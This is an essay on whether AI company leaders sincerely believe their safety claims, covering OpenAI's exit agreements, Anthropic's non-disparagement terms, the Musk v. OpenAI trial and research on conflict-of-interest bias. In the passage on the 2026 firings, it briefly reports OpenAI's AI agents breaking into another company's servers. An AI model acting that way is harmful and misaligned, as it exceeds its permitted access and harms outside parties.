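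That June, anonymous whistleblowers filed complaints about OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a letter of 1 July on their behalf urged the SEC to act. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), they alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their federal right to compensation for whistleblowing. The SEC can pay informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, so a waiver would remove a strong incentive to report wrongdoing.

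The 2024 release partly supports this allegation. It expressly let former employees give information to government agencies, but it required them to give up any money they might recover if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. Whether that wording covered an SEC reward is debatable, but someone with seven days to decide might well have thought it did.

The whistleblowers' lawyer said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI to say by 15 August whether it had removed the restrictive terms and, if so, to send him the new versions (Grassley, 2024).

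### Did Altman know?

Altman said he did not know about the provision for cancelling equity, which is in the agreement he signed. He signed it three times, once for the OpenAI company that managed Aestas and twice for Aestas's members, for whom that company had the power to sign. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

Altman's signatures show that he had the chance to know about the clause, but not whether he read the agreement. They rule out the explanation that junior staff added the clause to papers that never reached him.

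One explanation is that Altman knew about the clause. It had existed since 2019, affected the largest part of many employees' pay, and protected a company whose reputation mattered a great deal to him. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had heard Altman deny knowledge of the clause at a staff meeting. But from Futurism's account, he seems to have disbelieved Altman because of the papers that Vox published, so his accusation adds little to those papers. He had also moved to Anthropic, a competitor. The judge did not accept the brief that his declaration supported, so no court has tested the accusation.

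Altman may instead have signed the agreement without reading it. Chief executives sign many long contracts that their lawyers have prepared, and this clause is on about the fiftieth page. It also looks fairly routine, because it requires only a release of claims. The ban on criticism was in the separate contract that Lightcap signed. Somebody who read the Aestas agreement closely would therefore have seen that OpenAI could cancel leavers' units, but could have missed that leavers were also being asked not to criticize the company.

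A third possibility is that lawyers copied aggressive terms in 2019 and nobody objected. This explains the clause's origin well, since releases and bans on criticism are both common in exit agreements, but it explains later events less well. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". When a former employee challenged the threat of cancellation, somebody at OpenAI decided to threaten him with exclusion from share sales instead. Vox could not establish who made that decision.

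The second and third explanations are compatible, and they account fairly well for Altman's part but much less well for Kwon's and Yoon's. The letter Kwon and Yoon signed is short and states plainly that departing employees must sign a release to keep their vested units. Kwon was also the company's chief lawyer. An assistant may have added their signatures to a standard form, but their ignorance is much harder to believe than Altman's.

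### What each explanation implies

If Altman knew, he lied to his staff and the public. That would be a good reason to doubt his other statements about matters only insiders can check, including how carefully OpenAI tests its models. It would not prove that he disbelieves the lesser-evil claim, because a sincere believer might silence critics to protect the company he considers the careful one. But people outside OpenAI need a way to learn if it stops being careful, and former employees are among the few who could tell them.

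If Altman signed without reading, his apology was honest. The lesser-evil claim is still weaker, because it depends on OpenAI being careful, and a chief executive who did not know that his company could cancel its employees' main form of pay was not being very careful. This is evidence about whether the claim is true, but it is little evidence of whether Altman believes it.

If the lawyers copied the terms and nobody objected, we learn little about any one person's motives but something about the organisation. For about five years, OpenAI said publicly that it wanted outside oversight while it used equity that departing employees had already earned to pressure the people who knew most to keep quiet, and senior staff either did not notice or did not mind.

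The papers don't establish which explanation is right. Emails between Altman and the company's lawyers, drafts with his comments, or notes from a meeting about the clause would be much better evidence of what he knew.

### Why a secret term is better evidence

A company has reasons to publicly promise that its staff may speak freely, whatever its leaders' motives. Suppose 95% of companies with sincere leaders and 90% of companies with insincere leaders would make this promise. Learning that a company had made it would then raise our confidence that its leaders are sincere from 50% to only 51%.

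Nobody writes a secret ban on criticism to impress the public, so the desire for a good reputation can't explain its terms. If 10% of companies with sincere leaders and 30% of those with insincere leaders would use such a ban, learning of one should lower our confidence that a company's leaders are sincere from 50% to 25%. These percentages are invented, and the result applies only to leaders who knew about the ban, so we should lower our confidence less for Altman than for Kwon.

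Secrecy also makes the copying explanation more plausible. Employees who could not discuss the contract could not easily complain together or embarrass the company into changing it, so a bad term could stay in place for years.

The contract also makes former employees' silence before May 2024 less reliable as evidence that they had few serious complaints. Many of them could not complain without risking their savings, and could not explain why they were silent.

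### Anthropic's non-disparagement terms

Anthropic had also asked some departing employees not to criticise it. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka posted about these agreements on the online forum LessWrong, which he runs. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied a few days later that the company had routinely included such terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity.

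Severance is extra pay that a company offers when somebody leaves, so an employee who refuses to sign gives up that pay but keeps everything already earned. If Anthropic had offered Hanne $50,000 in severance and she had refused to sign, she would have lost the $50,000 but kept her $1.5 million.

The two companies were more alike in their secrecy about the agreements. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to reveal that it existed, though Anthropic had since released him from it. Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about this, the same charitable explanation people have offered for Altman.

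McCandlish acknowledged that the routine use of these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission. He said that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. This commitment was narrower than OpenAI's release of its former staff, which was not limited to safety. Anthropic began making the changes about a week after OpenAI's reversal, when any AI company with similar terms could see that it might face the same criticism. Its response is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, but its original terms were much less coercive than OpenAI's.

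### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

In May 2024, OpenAI told Vox, "We have not and never will take away vested equity." It was less definite about share sales, saying only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change. In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had changed its policy so that current and former employees could sell on the same terms.

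Markov's case was an informal test of the promise. In April 2025, eleven months after OpenAI made it, he publicly called Altman a person of low integrity in a brief supporting a lawsuit against the company. He told Fortune that a large fraction of his life's savings was still in OpenAI equity. Eleven other former employees, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, joined the brief. Under the old contract, those who had signed it would have been risking their equity. OpenAI seems to have kept its word to them, although breaking it in the middle of a famous lawsuit would have been a public relations disaster.

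A harder case came on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator investigating an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

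In Chan's report, neither side mentions the three researchers' equity or exit terms. OpenAI's 2024 promise had no exception for people it dismisses, so cancelling their vested equity would break it. All three openly criticised the company within days, and Balesni wrote that it had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. They are therefore unlikely to have signed a ban on criticism when they left, but their criticism does not show whether OpenAI offered them such a contract or whether they still have their shares.

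It is also unclear whether the dismissals were fair. A company can reasonably dismiss people who share confidential information without permission, and OpenAI may have good reasons not to describe what they shared. But it gave few specifics, and according to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he sent. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR published a detailed report on this incident, but only because OpenAI had given it access.

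OpenAI's 2024 promise, even if kept, protects only equity that has already vested. If OpenAI dismissed Hanne after three years, she would keep her $1.5 million but lose the unvested $500,000 and her salary. Colleagues who saw this might be more careful about what they told an outside evaluator, even if they had signed nothing.

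## Private papers and sworn testimony from Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI provides more direct evidence of what its executives were thinking than the company's exit contracts, which show only what they signed. The lawsuit made public their emails, call notes and testimony, along with parts of Greg Brockman's private journal. The most revealing papers date from 2017, when OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would control a for-profit company and how much of it each of them would own.

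### What Musk alleged and what the court decided

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit, and sued again in federal court in August. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had taken his money for a charity and then, with Microsoft's help, turned it into a business that made them rich. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. Shortly before the trial, he asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. That makes greed a less likely motive, although a defeat for OpenAI would still have helped his own AI company, xAI.

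OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reported. They also argued that he had waited too long to sue.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She still sent the case to trial in January 2026. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial opened in Oakland on 27 April. The two main claims left were breach of charitable trust, which means using a charity's money for a purpose other than the one the donor gave it for, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that one ought in fairness to give back.

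On 18 May, nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The time limits were two years for one claim and three for the other, so anything he could have sued over before August 2021 was too old for both. The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

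Musk complained that the court had decided only "a calendar technicality", and he was right that the jurors never reached his allegations. But even a verdict on those allegations would not have settled whether OpenAI's leaders are sincere, because the jurors would have been deciding whether Musk had attached binding conditions to his gifts and whether the defendants had broken them. Someone who fully believed the lesser-evil claim might break such conditions to stay ahead of a worse rival, and someone who wanted only money might keep them on a lawyer's advice. During the trial the judge said that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported, but the jurors did not have to say whom they believed to reach their verdict.

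### How the founders talked about danger and pay

In private, the founders talked as if they believed AI was dangerous. In February 2016, while approving higher pay offers to recruits, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes Brockman's notes of a September 2017 call on which Ilya Sutskever suggested defining the mission as "to minimize ex [existential] risk by building friendly AGI". People who had invented the danger for publicity would have had little reason to pretend on a private call. But Musk was OpenAI's main donor, and the others knew that he cared about this subject.

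In January 2016, when OpenAI was promising to share its research with the world, Sutskever emailed the other founders that it should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the email in 2024. The damaging reading is that the founders advertised openness to attract idealistic researchers while already planning to drop it. Sutskever's stated reason for becoming less open was that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of computing power build an unsafe AI. He probably meant this, since he didn't need to impress the other founders. But the recruits who joined because of the promise didn't know it was temporary.

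In his May 2015 email to Musk, before OpenAI was founded, Altman proposed startup-like compensation for the people doing the work. According to founding documents quoted by The Information, OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person", but by the summer of 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company in which they would own shares.

### Musk's own wish for control and equity

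Musk took part in those discussions and was enthusiastic at first. On the September call he said that OpenAI had to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that was a "B-corp or C-corp or something". A C-corp is an ordinary company, and "B-corp" was the founders' shorthand for a public benefit corporation (PBC). He added that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". This doesn't prove that he saw the PBC form as public relations, because people who want to do the right thing usually want to be seen doing it as well. At the trial Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit entity and objected only to "stealing the charity", according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

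The founders fell out over who would be in charge. Local News Matters reported that Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11% each. OpenAI says that Musk demanded full control as well as majority equity, and told them he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI is Musk's opponent in the case, but Altman repeated part of its account under oath. He testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. According to Bloomberg, Altman recalled that when the others asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children.

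Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, and the email became public through the lawsuit. They told Musk that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that his terms would give him a path to becoming the dictator. They also wrote that they could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Nine years later, Altman told Vanity Fair that power was closer than money to the truth about his motives.

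Musk replied that they should either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. He later tried to persuade them to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and left the board in February 2018.

Musk's conduct makes his later shock at the idea of a for-profit OpenAI hard to believe, though it does not excuse anything Altman or Brockman did. It also gives Brockman and Sutskever a reason for wanting him out that was unrelated to money. In 2017, they saw Musk as one of the worse actors in the lesser-evil claim.

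### "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Brockman was also thinking about money. In a journal entry from late that summer or autumn, he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Fortune (2026), he added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

The date of the entry affects how bad it looks. Local News Matters puts it in August 2017, when all the founders, including Musk, were openly negotiating over a for-profit company. It would have been odd for Brockman not to wonder what his share might be worth. Fortune puts it in September, and Atkins (2026) reported in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* that Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. If the later date is right, he was at least considering going back on what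 he had just told OpenAI's biggest donor, because a nonprofit could never have made him a billionaire.

At the trial, Brockman called the entry an "expression of a frustration, not a plan", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*. He also said that a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. The second explanation is easier to believe, because a question about how to reach a particular sum sounds more like a calculation than an outburst. The sum was also plausible under the plan. An 11% stake would be worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion, and in November the founders told Musk that they would eventually need to raise $10 billion.

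Brockman testified that his stake is now worth far more than that, close to $30 billion, and that he put in no money to get it. That is about 3.5% of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether Brockman had given the other $29 billion back to the nonprofit, and Brockman eventually conceded that he had not. He cited the nonprofit's own stake, which he estimated to be worth as much as $200 billion, as proof that OpenAI had served its mission.

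Molo's question shows less about Brockman's motives than it seems to, because very few people give away 97% of their wealth, whether or not they believe in their work. Brockman's answer doesn't help him much either. A for-profit OpenAI enriched both him and the charity, so its success can't show which of the two he was working for.

The entry is better evidence of Brockman's motives than the size of the stake, because it shows that he was thinking about his own fortune while helping to decide what kind of organisation OpenAI should be. It also shows that he wanted to stay free to choose OpenAI's direction, and the public extracts don't show which he would have given up to keep the other.

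### The notes of 6 November 2017

By November the for-profit negotiations had collapsed, and Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on his terms. OpenAI says these included two more board seats for him and a promise that they would not quit for some time. Brockman's entry for 6 November describes a breakfast with Sutskever, from which the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", and then a meeting with Musk. Musk's lawyers based much of their case on a few lines of this entry.

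Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as Brockman worrying about how to hide his plans. OpenAI replied that he was explaining to himself why he should not make a promise he might break. OpenAI's reading is more convincing, because in the next line of the longer extract Brockman drafted a more honest statement, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went.

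Brockman also wrote that he could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit without "a very nasty fight", and that he expected Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". This line is harder to explain, and the word "correctly" makes it damaging. OpenAI says that he and Sutskever were still weighing Musk's terms, thought it would be deceptive to accept them and then form a company anyway, and so never accepted them. It concludes in its post that "No one ever lied to Elon."

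That answers a narrower charge than the one the judge had in mind. In her January 2026 order, which the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes, she noted that in late 2017 and early 2018 Altman said he "remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure" and that he and Brockman both gave assurances about it. People can mislead a donor by sounding enthusiastic, even if they never formally accept his terms. The judge wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive. At that stage she had to decide only whether a jury could reasonably read them that way, and she did not find that he had deceived anyone.

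Brockman also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and called this "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, a year after Musk left. Musk's side treated the entry as a confession in advance. OpenAI says that Musk left voluntarily, supported the others in seeking billions of dollars elsewhere, and saw no chance that they would succeed. If that is true, creating the for-profit arm was not quite what Brockman had called wrong, though after writing those words he might have been expected to ask for Musk's clear consent.

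The same entry contains some of the best evidence in Brockman's favour. His first choice was a B-corp with a suitable control structure, his second was a well-funded nonprofit, and his third was "us quitting and doing our own thing". He also wrote that they preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla. A founder who cared only about money would surely have ranked his own start-up above a nonprofit in which he could never own shares. Brockman might have feared losing OpenAI's staff and name if he left, but the ranking still suggests that becoming rich was not his only aim, or even his main one.

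In the entry, Brockman also wrote down a question about Musk's sincerity, either his own or from Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI. The question was why Musk wouldn't risk his own money and give up on Mars if he really thought AGI would "change everything". That is a fair question, but one could ask something similar of Brockman, who keeps $30 billion.

### How private writing can mislead

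A journal, like OpenAI's secret exit terms, is usually better evidence of motive than a press release because the writer has nobody to impress. Brockman had no reason to invent a wish for $1 billion. He also wrote before he knew how things would turn out, whereas the witnesses in 2026 were recalling events from nearly nine years earlier, with lawyers to prepare them and, in some cases, billions of dollars at stake. People can make excuses to themselves in a journal, but a writer who is flattering himself rarely predicts, as Brockman did, that his opponent will "correctly" call him dishonest.

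The main problem is that opposing lawyers choose what the public sees. Suppose an idealistic founder writes 300 journal entries in a year, and each has a 1% chance of containing an embarrassing thought about money. A lawyer who reads all 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one such entry. If the founder were greedy and the chance were 10% per entry, the lawyer would almost certainly find one too. So if we initially thought the two kinds of founder equally likely, learning that the lawyer had found at least one entry should raise our estimate that the founder is greedy only from 50% to 51%. The number of such entries would be far more useful, because we would expect about 3 from the idealistic founder and 30 from the greedy one. Outsiders cannot count them, since they have seen only extracts from Brockman's journal.

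OpenAI also chose which extracts to publish. In its post, it criticises Musk's lawyers for quoting snippets and prints much longer passages, which change the meaning of some of the snippets. But it omits the text directly after the sentence about not having been honest with Musk. The missing lines may be irrelevant or private, or they may be the ones that would best explain what Brockman meant.

Private papers are also hard to interpret because they can record passing thoughts. Most people have at some time imagined quitting, getting rich or getting rid of a colleague, and done nothing about it. A private thought is more informative when the writer later acts on it, as Brockman did by helping to create a for-profit arm and accepting a large stake. By that standard, he was serious about wanting a for-profit company, but the $1 billion figure may well have been a passing thought.

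The lawsuit also exposed the private papers of only one of the two companies, OpenAI. No comparable case has revealed what Anthropic's founders wrote to each other about money and control in 2021, so the absence of embarrassing entries from them is not evidence that their motives were better.

### Sworn testimony about the mission and Altman's honesty

Sutskever's testimony on 11 May helps both sides. He said he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). OpenAI was then a nonprofit and could not give him shares, so he made a real sacrifice, even though the nonprofit's tax filing for 2016 lists his pay as about $1.9 million. That sacrifice is good evidence that he believed in the project in 2015. His stake is now worth about $7 billion, which he could hardly have expected at the time.

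He also told the court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure". A sincere believer could say this, and it is sensible up to a point, because a legal structure is only a means to an end. But the same reasoning would excuse the people a safeguard restrains for abandoning it whenever they decided it was in the way.

Sutskever's evidence about Altman was harsher. He confirmed that in 2023 he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of setting his executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). So the directors prepared badly for the dismissal that November, but at least one of them had been thinking about it for a long time.

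Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave similar evidence by video. She testified that Altman sowed distrust among senior leaders and was deceptive with them, "creating chaos", according to AI Law Wiki. She had still wanted him to stay on as chief executive, which makes her criticism more believable because she does not seem to have made it to get rid of him. She and Sutskever have both since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution, but Sutskever's testimony could only hurt the value of his own $7 billion stake in OpenAI.

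Both witnesses described how Altman dealt with colleagues, and someone can mislead colleagues and still believe that AI is dangerous. Their testimony mainly makes his word less reliable, so unless documents or independent witnesses support his account of his motives, it should count for less than it would if his colleagues had found him honest.

Sutskever also said he signed the letter calling for Altman's return, only days after voting to dismiss him, because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. A less flattering explanation is that he wanted to protect his fortune in OpenAI shares. If his own account is true, he preferred OpenAI under a chief executive he considered a liar to no OpenAI at all.

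## What experiments and other companies' histories show

Ilya Sutskever may have sincerely believed he was saving OpenAI when he signed the letter asking for Altman's return, and his shares may still have helped him believe it. Nobody can rerun that week without the shares, but experimenters can do something similar by randomly choosing which volunteers have a stake in the answer to a question.

### How quickly people believe their own side

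In 1993, George Loewenstein and his colleagues gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the same file on a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist hit by a car was suing the driver for $100,000. The evidence conflicted on whether the driver's drinking earlier that day had affected him, and no witness saw the collision. The researchers randomly made each student the plaintiff or the defendant, asked them to predict the judge's award, and then paired them off to negotiate. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the plaintiffs' predictions were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', a gap of nearly half the $30,560 award. The two sides' ideas of a fair settlement differed by $17,709.

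These students may have read the file selectively because they knew which side they were on. To test this, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, told some bargainers their role before they read the case and others only afterwards. Those who knew beforehand settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. They called the replication a success, although their statistical analysis supported no effect more than it supported an effect. So when bargainers learn their role may matter less than the original experiment suggested.

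Stronger recent evidence indicates that the role itself matters. In a classroom exercise reported in Spamann (2019), *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, nearly 400 law students argued or judged a mock Supreme Court case. Most read about the case for half an hour or less and then argued it for ten minutes. In an anonymous survey straight afterwards, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The argument was over, so the students gained nothing by favouring their side. Reminding some of them to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

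### Auditors who knew they were supposed to be neutral

Auditors are more like AI executives than law students are, since other people rely on their professional judgement and someone with an interest in the answer pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

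The effect is small, about one extra approval for every two or three auditors across the five problems. But the auditors were only imagining a client, and they had reasons to be careful. The consent form stated that the study was about auditor independence and bias, and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after it was convicted of obstructing justice.

In a second experiment, Moore and his co-authors put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and their two agents. The groups bargained over an invented company that a panel of finance and accounting professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of the professors' figure. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and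 the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

An agent who was only pretending to agree with the client would have dropped the pretence to collect the bonus. The agents also knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $130,000, but the valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

The experiment also tested three ways of paying the agents. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client to reward them with future business. The method of payment made no significant difference to their private valuations. But there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients despite having no financial reason to.

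This weakens the argument that Altman's lack of equity is a safeguard. Owning no shares may make him less greedy on OpenAI's behalf, but he has been on OpenAI's side for more than a decade, and Spamann's students became biased after 40 minutes or less in a role. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are in a better position because they do not work for the company. But if they began to see themselves as part of its team, they would probably start to favour it without being paid to.

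### Persuading oneself before advising others

*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether money can change what an adviser believes. The experiments used more than 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, according to Institutional Investor's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors*. Each adviser recommended one of two investments to a client and received a commission that depended on the recommendation.

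In one experiment, some advisers learned which investment paid them a higher commission before they looked at the investments, while others learned this only after judging the investments privately. Those who knew from the start gave more biased advice, and the commission also changed which investment they believed was better. A simple willingness to lie for money would not explain the difference, because both groups knew about the commission when they made their recommendation. An adviser who had already formed an honest opinion found it harder to give the profitable advice without feeling dishonest.

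Advisers kept giving biased advice when they had only a flimsy justification for it, but stopped when Gneezy and colleagues removed every justification. People seem to need some ambiguity to persuade themselves, and the lesser-evil claim has plenty, because nobody can check whether a rival would have built the same model a year later or whether a company's good example has made its competitors safer. A model's score on a fixed safety test leaves less room for wishful thinking, at least if the company chose the passing score before seeing the result.

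A financial stake can therefore distort a sincere belief. Suppose an executive would delay a model with more than a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, and an impartial reading of the evidence puts the chance at 7%. The buyers' agents in Moore's experiment gave estimates 30% below the professors'. An executive who underestimated the risk by the same proportion would put it at 4.9% and release the model. He would not be lying, and he would pass any test of sincerity, including a search of his private journal.

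The distortion probably doesn't affect every part of the lesser-evil claim equally. The belief that AI is dangerous is fairly inconvenient for someone who sells it, although it can also make the product sound powerful. It is much more convenient to believe that AI is inevitable and that one's own company is unusually careful. So we should trust executives more when they say AI might be catastrophic than when they say they are the right people to build it.

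### Can people correct for the bias?

Telling people about the bias does not seem to help much. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes earlier work in which bargainers who learned about the bias expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

A more demanding exercise worked better. The three researchers gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them to write down the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award. Without the exercise, the two sides' predictions differed by about $21,800 and 35% of pairs failed to settle, compared with $4,700 and 4% with it.

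The exercise has been less successful elsewhere. When Stark and Milyavsky tried it on 468 students from 12 law schools, it reduced the bias in the students' predictions but not in their views of what would be fair. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study in which other researchers tried a similar exercise with practising lawyers working on real cases. It did not help, and those researchers suspected that bias is harder to correct in people with more invested in the outcome.

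An executive who publicly sets out the best objections to his own company's strategy is doing something like this exercise. Amodei did some of it when he conceded that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. This is mildly reassuring about his reasoning, but the experience with practising lawyers suggests that he should also ask people with no stake in Anthropic to list the objections.

### From a $3 bonus to a $20 billion stake

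None of these experiments can measure how much $20 billion of Anthropic shares biases a founder's judgement. A founder has much more to gain than a volunteer and has had years to think of justifications, which could make the bias worse. But a founder also has more to lose from a mistake, and may think harder as a result. A volunteer who overvalued an invented company lost only $3, while a founder who underestimates a model's danger could lose the company and, if the worst fears about AI are right, die in the resulting catastrophe.

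Money also matters less to people who already have a lot of it. Another billion dollars may influence a founder less than the wish to have been right, or loyalty to longtime colleagues. Giving away 80% of the shares would do little to weaken either of those motives.

AI executives are also hard to compare with people who were assigned a side at random, because the executives chose theirs. Someone who already believed that careful people should build AI would naturally have gone to work for a company that said so, and the match between that person's beliefs and interests would not be a sign of bias. Altman made the lesser-evil argument before OpenAI existed, but this counts only slightly in his favour because he was already proposing the new organisation in the same email.

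The experiments are still a good reason to have someone outside the company make some of the decisions, even if everyone inside it is honest.

### What one-dollar chief executives received instead

Records of what executives and companies have done avoid the problem of tiny stakes, but they make it harder to separate cause from effect. For example, some chief executives have given up nearly all their salary, and researchers can check what else they were paid.

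*The Ruse of a One-Dollar CEO Salary*, a paper by Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, covers about 50 American chief executives who had taken a salary of one dollar or less. These executives gave up roughly $600,000 in salary on average but received about $2 million in other pay, mostly connected to their companies' shares. They also tended to be richer, more overconfident and more influential than other chief executives. Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang concluded that the tiny salary was usually a way to draw attention away from a large pay package.

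The word "ruse" is a little strong. Shareholders may prefer to pay a chief executive in shares, which are worth less if the company does badly, and some of the executives may have given up their salaries because their companies were in trouble. With only about 50 cases, a few unusual ones could also skew the averages. But the study gives a good reason to ignore a low salary until one has seen the rest of the executive's pay.

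Altman does fairly well by this standard. His salary is small, and OpenAI has not followed the usual pattern of making up for it with shares. The nearest equivalent is his stake in Helion, but he bought that with his own money rather than receiving it in place of a salary.

### Do public benefit corporations behave differently?

If PBC status required a real sacrifice of profit, investors who wanted only money would avoid PBCs or demand a discount. *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), a study of early investment in PBCs by Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, found that nearly 300 of them had raised about $2.5 billion between 2013 and 2019, and that ordinary venture capital funds were among their backers.

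This suggests that many investors did not expect PBC status to cost them much. They may have thought that a social mission would attract customers, or that directors would rarely use their freedom to put the mission first. In either case, a founder with no interest in the public good could also have adopted the status with little sacrifice, so adopting it is weak evidence of sincerity. But the average PBC in the study raised only about $8 million, and investors may pay more attention to the legal form when they have billions at risk. OpenAI's investors did care about its profit cap.

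Companies have not always met even the modest duties that come with the status. In 2015 the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he checked, the version of the form that most states use, had published the annual report on their social performance that the law required. Many were tiny businesses that may not have known about the rule, so this is better evidence that nobody enforced it than that their owners were insincere. Many more people are watching OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general can hold OpenAI to its reporting promise.

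### Companies that pledged to serve everyone

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared in a statement with 181 signatures that companies should serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, then both at Harvard Law School, investigated whether the signatories had meant it.

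They first asked each company who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said their board had not approved it. A chief executive would normally ask the board before making a major change to the company's purpose, so the signatories probably did not think they were making one.

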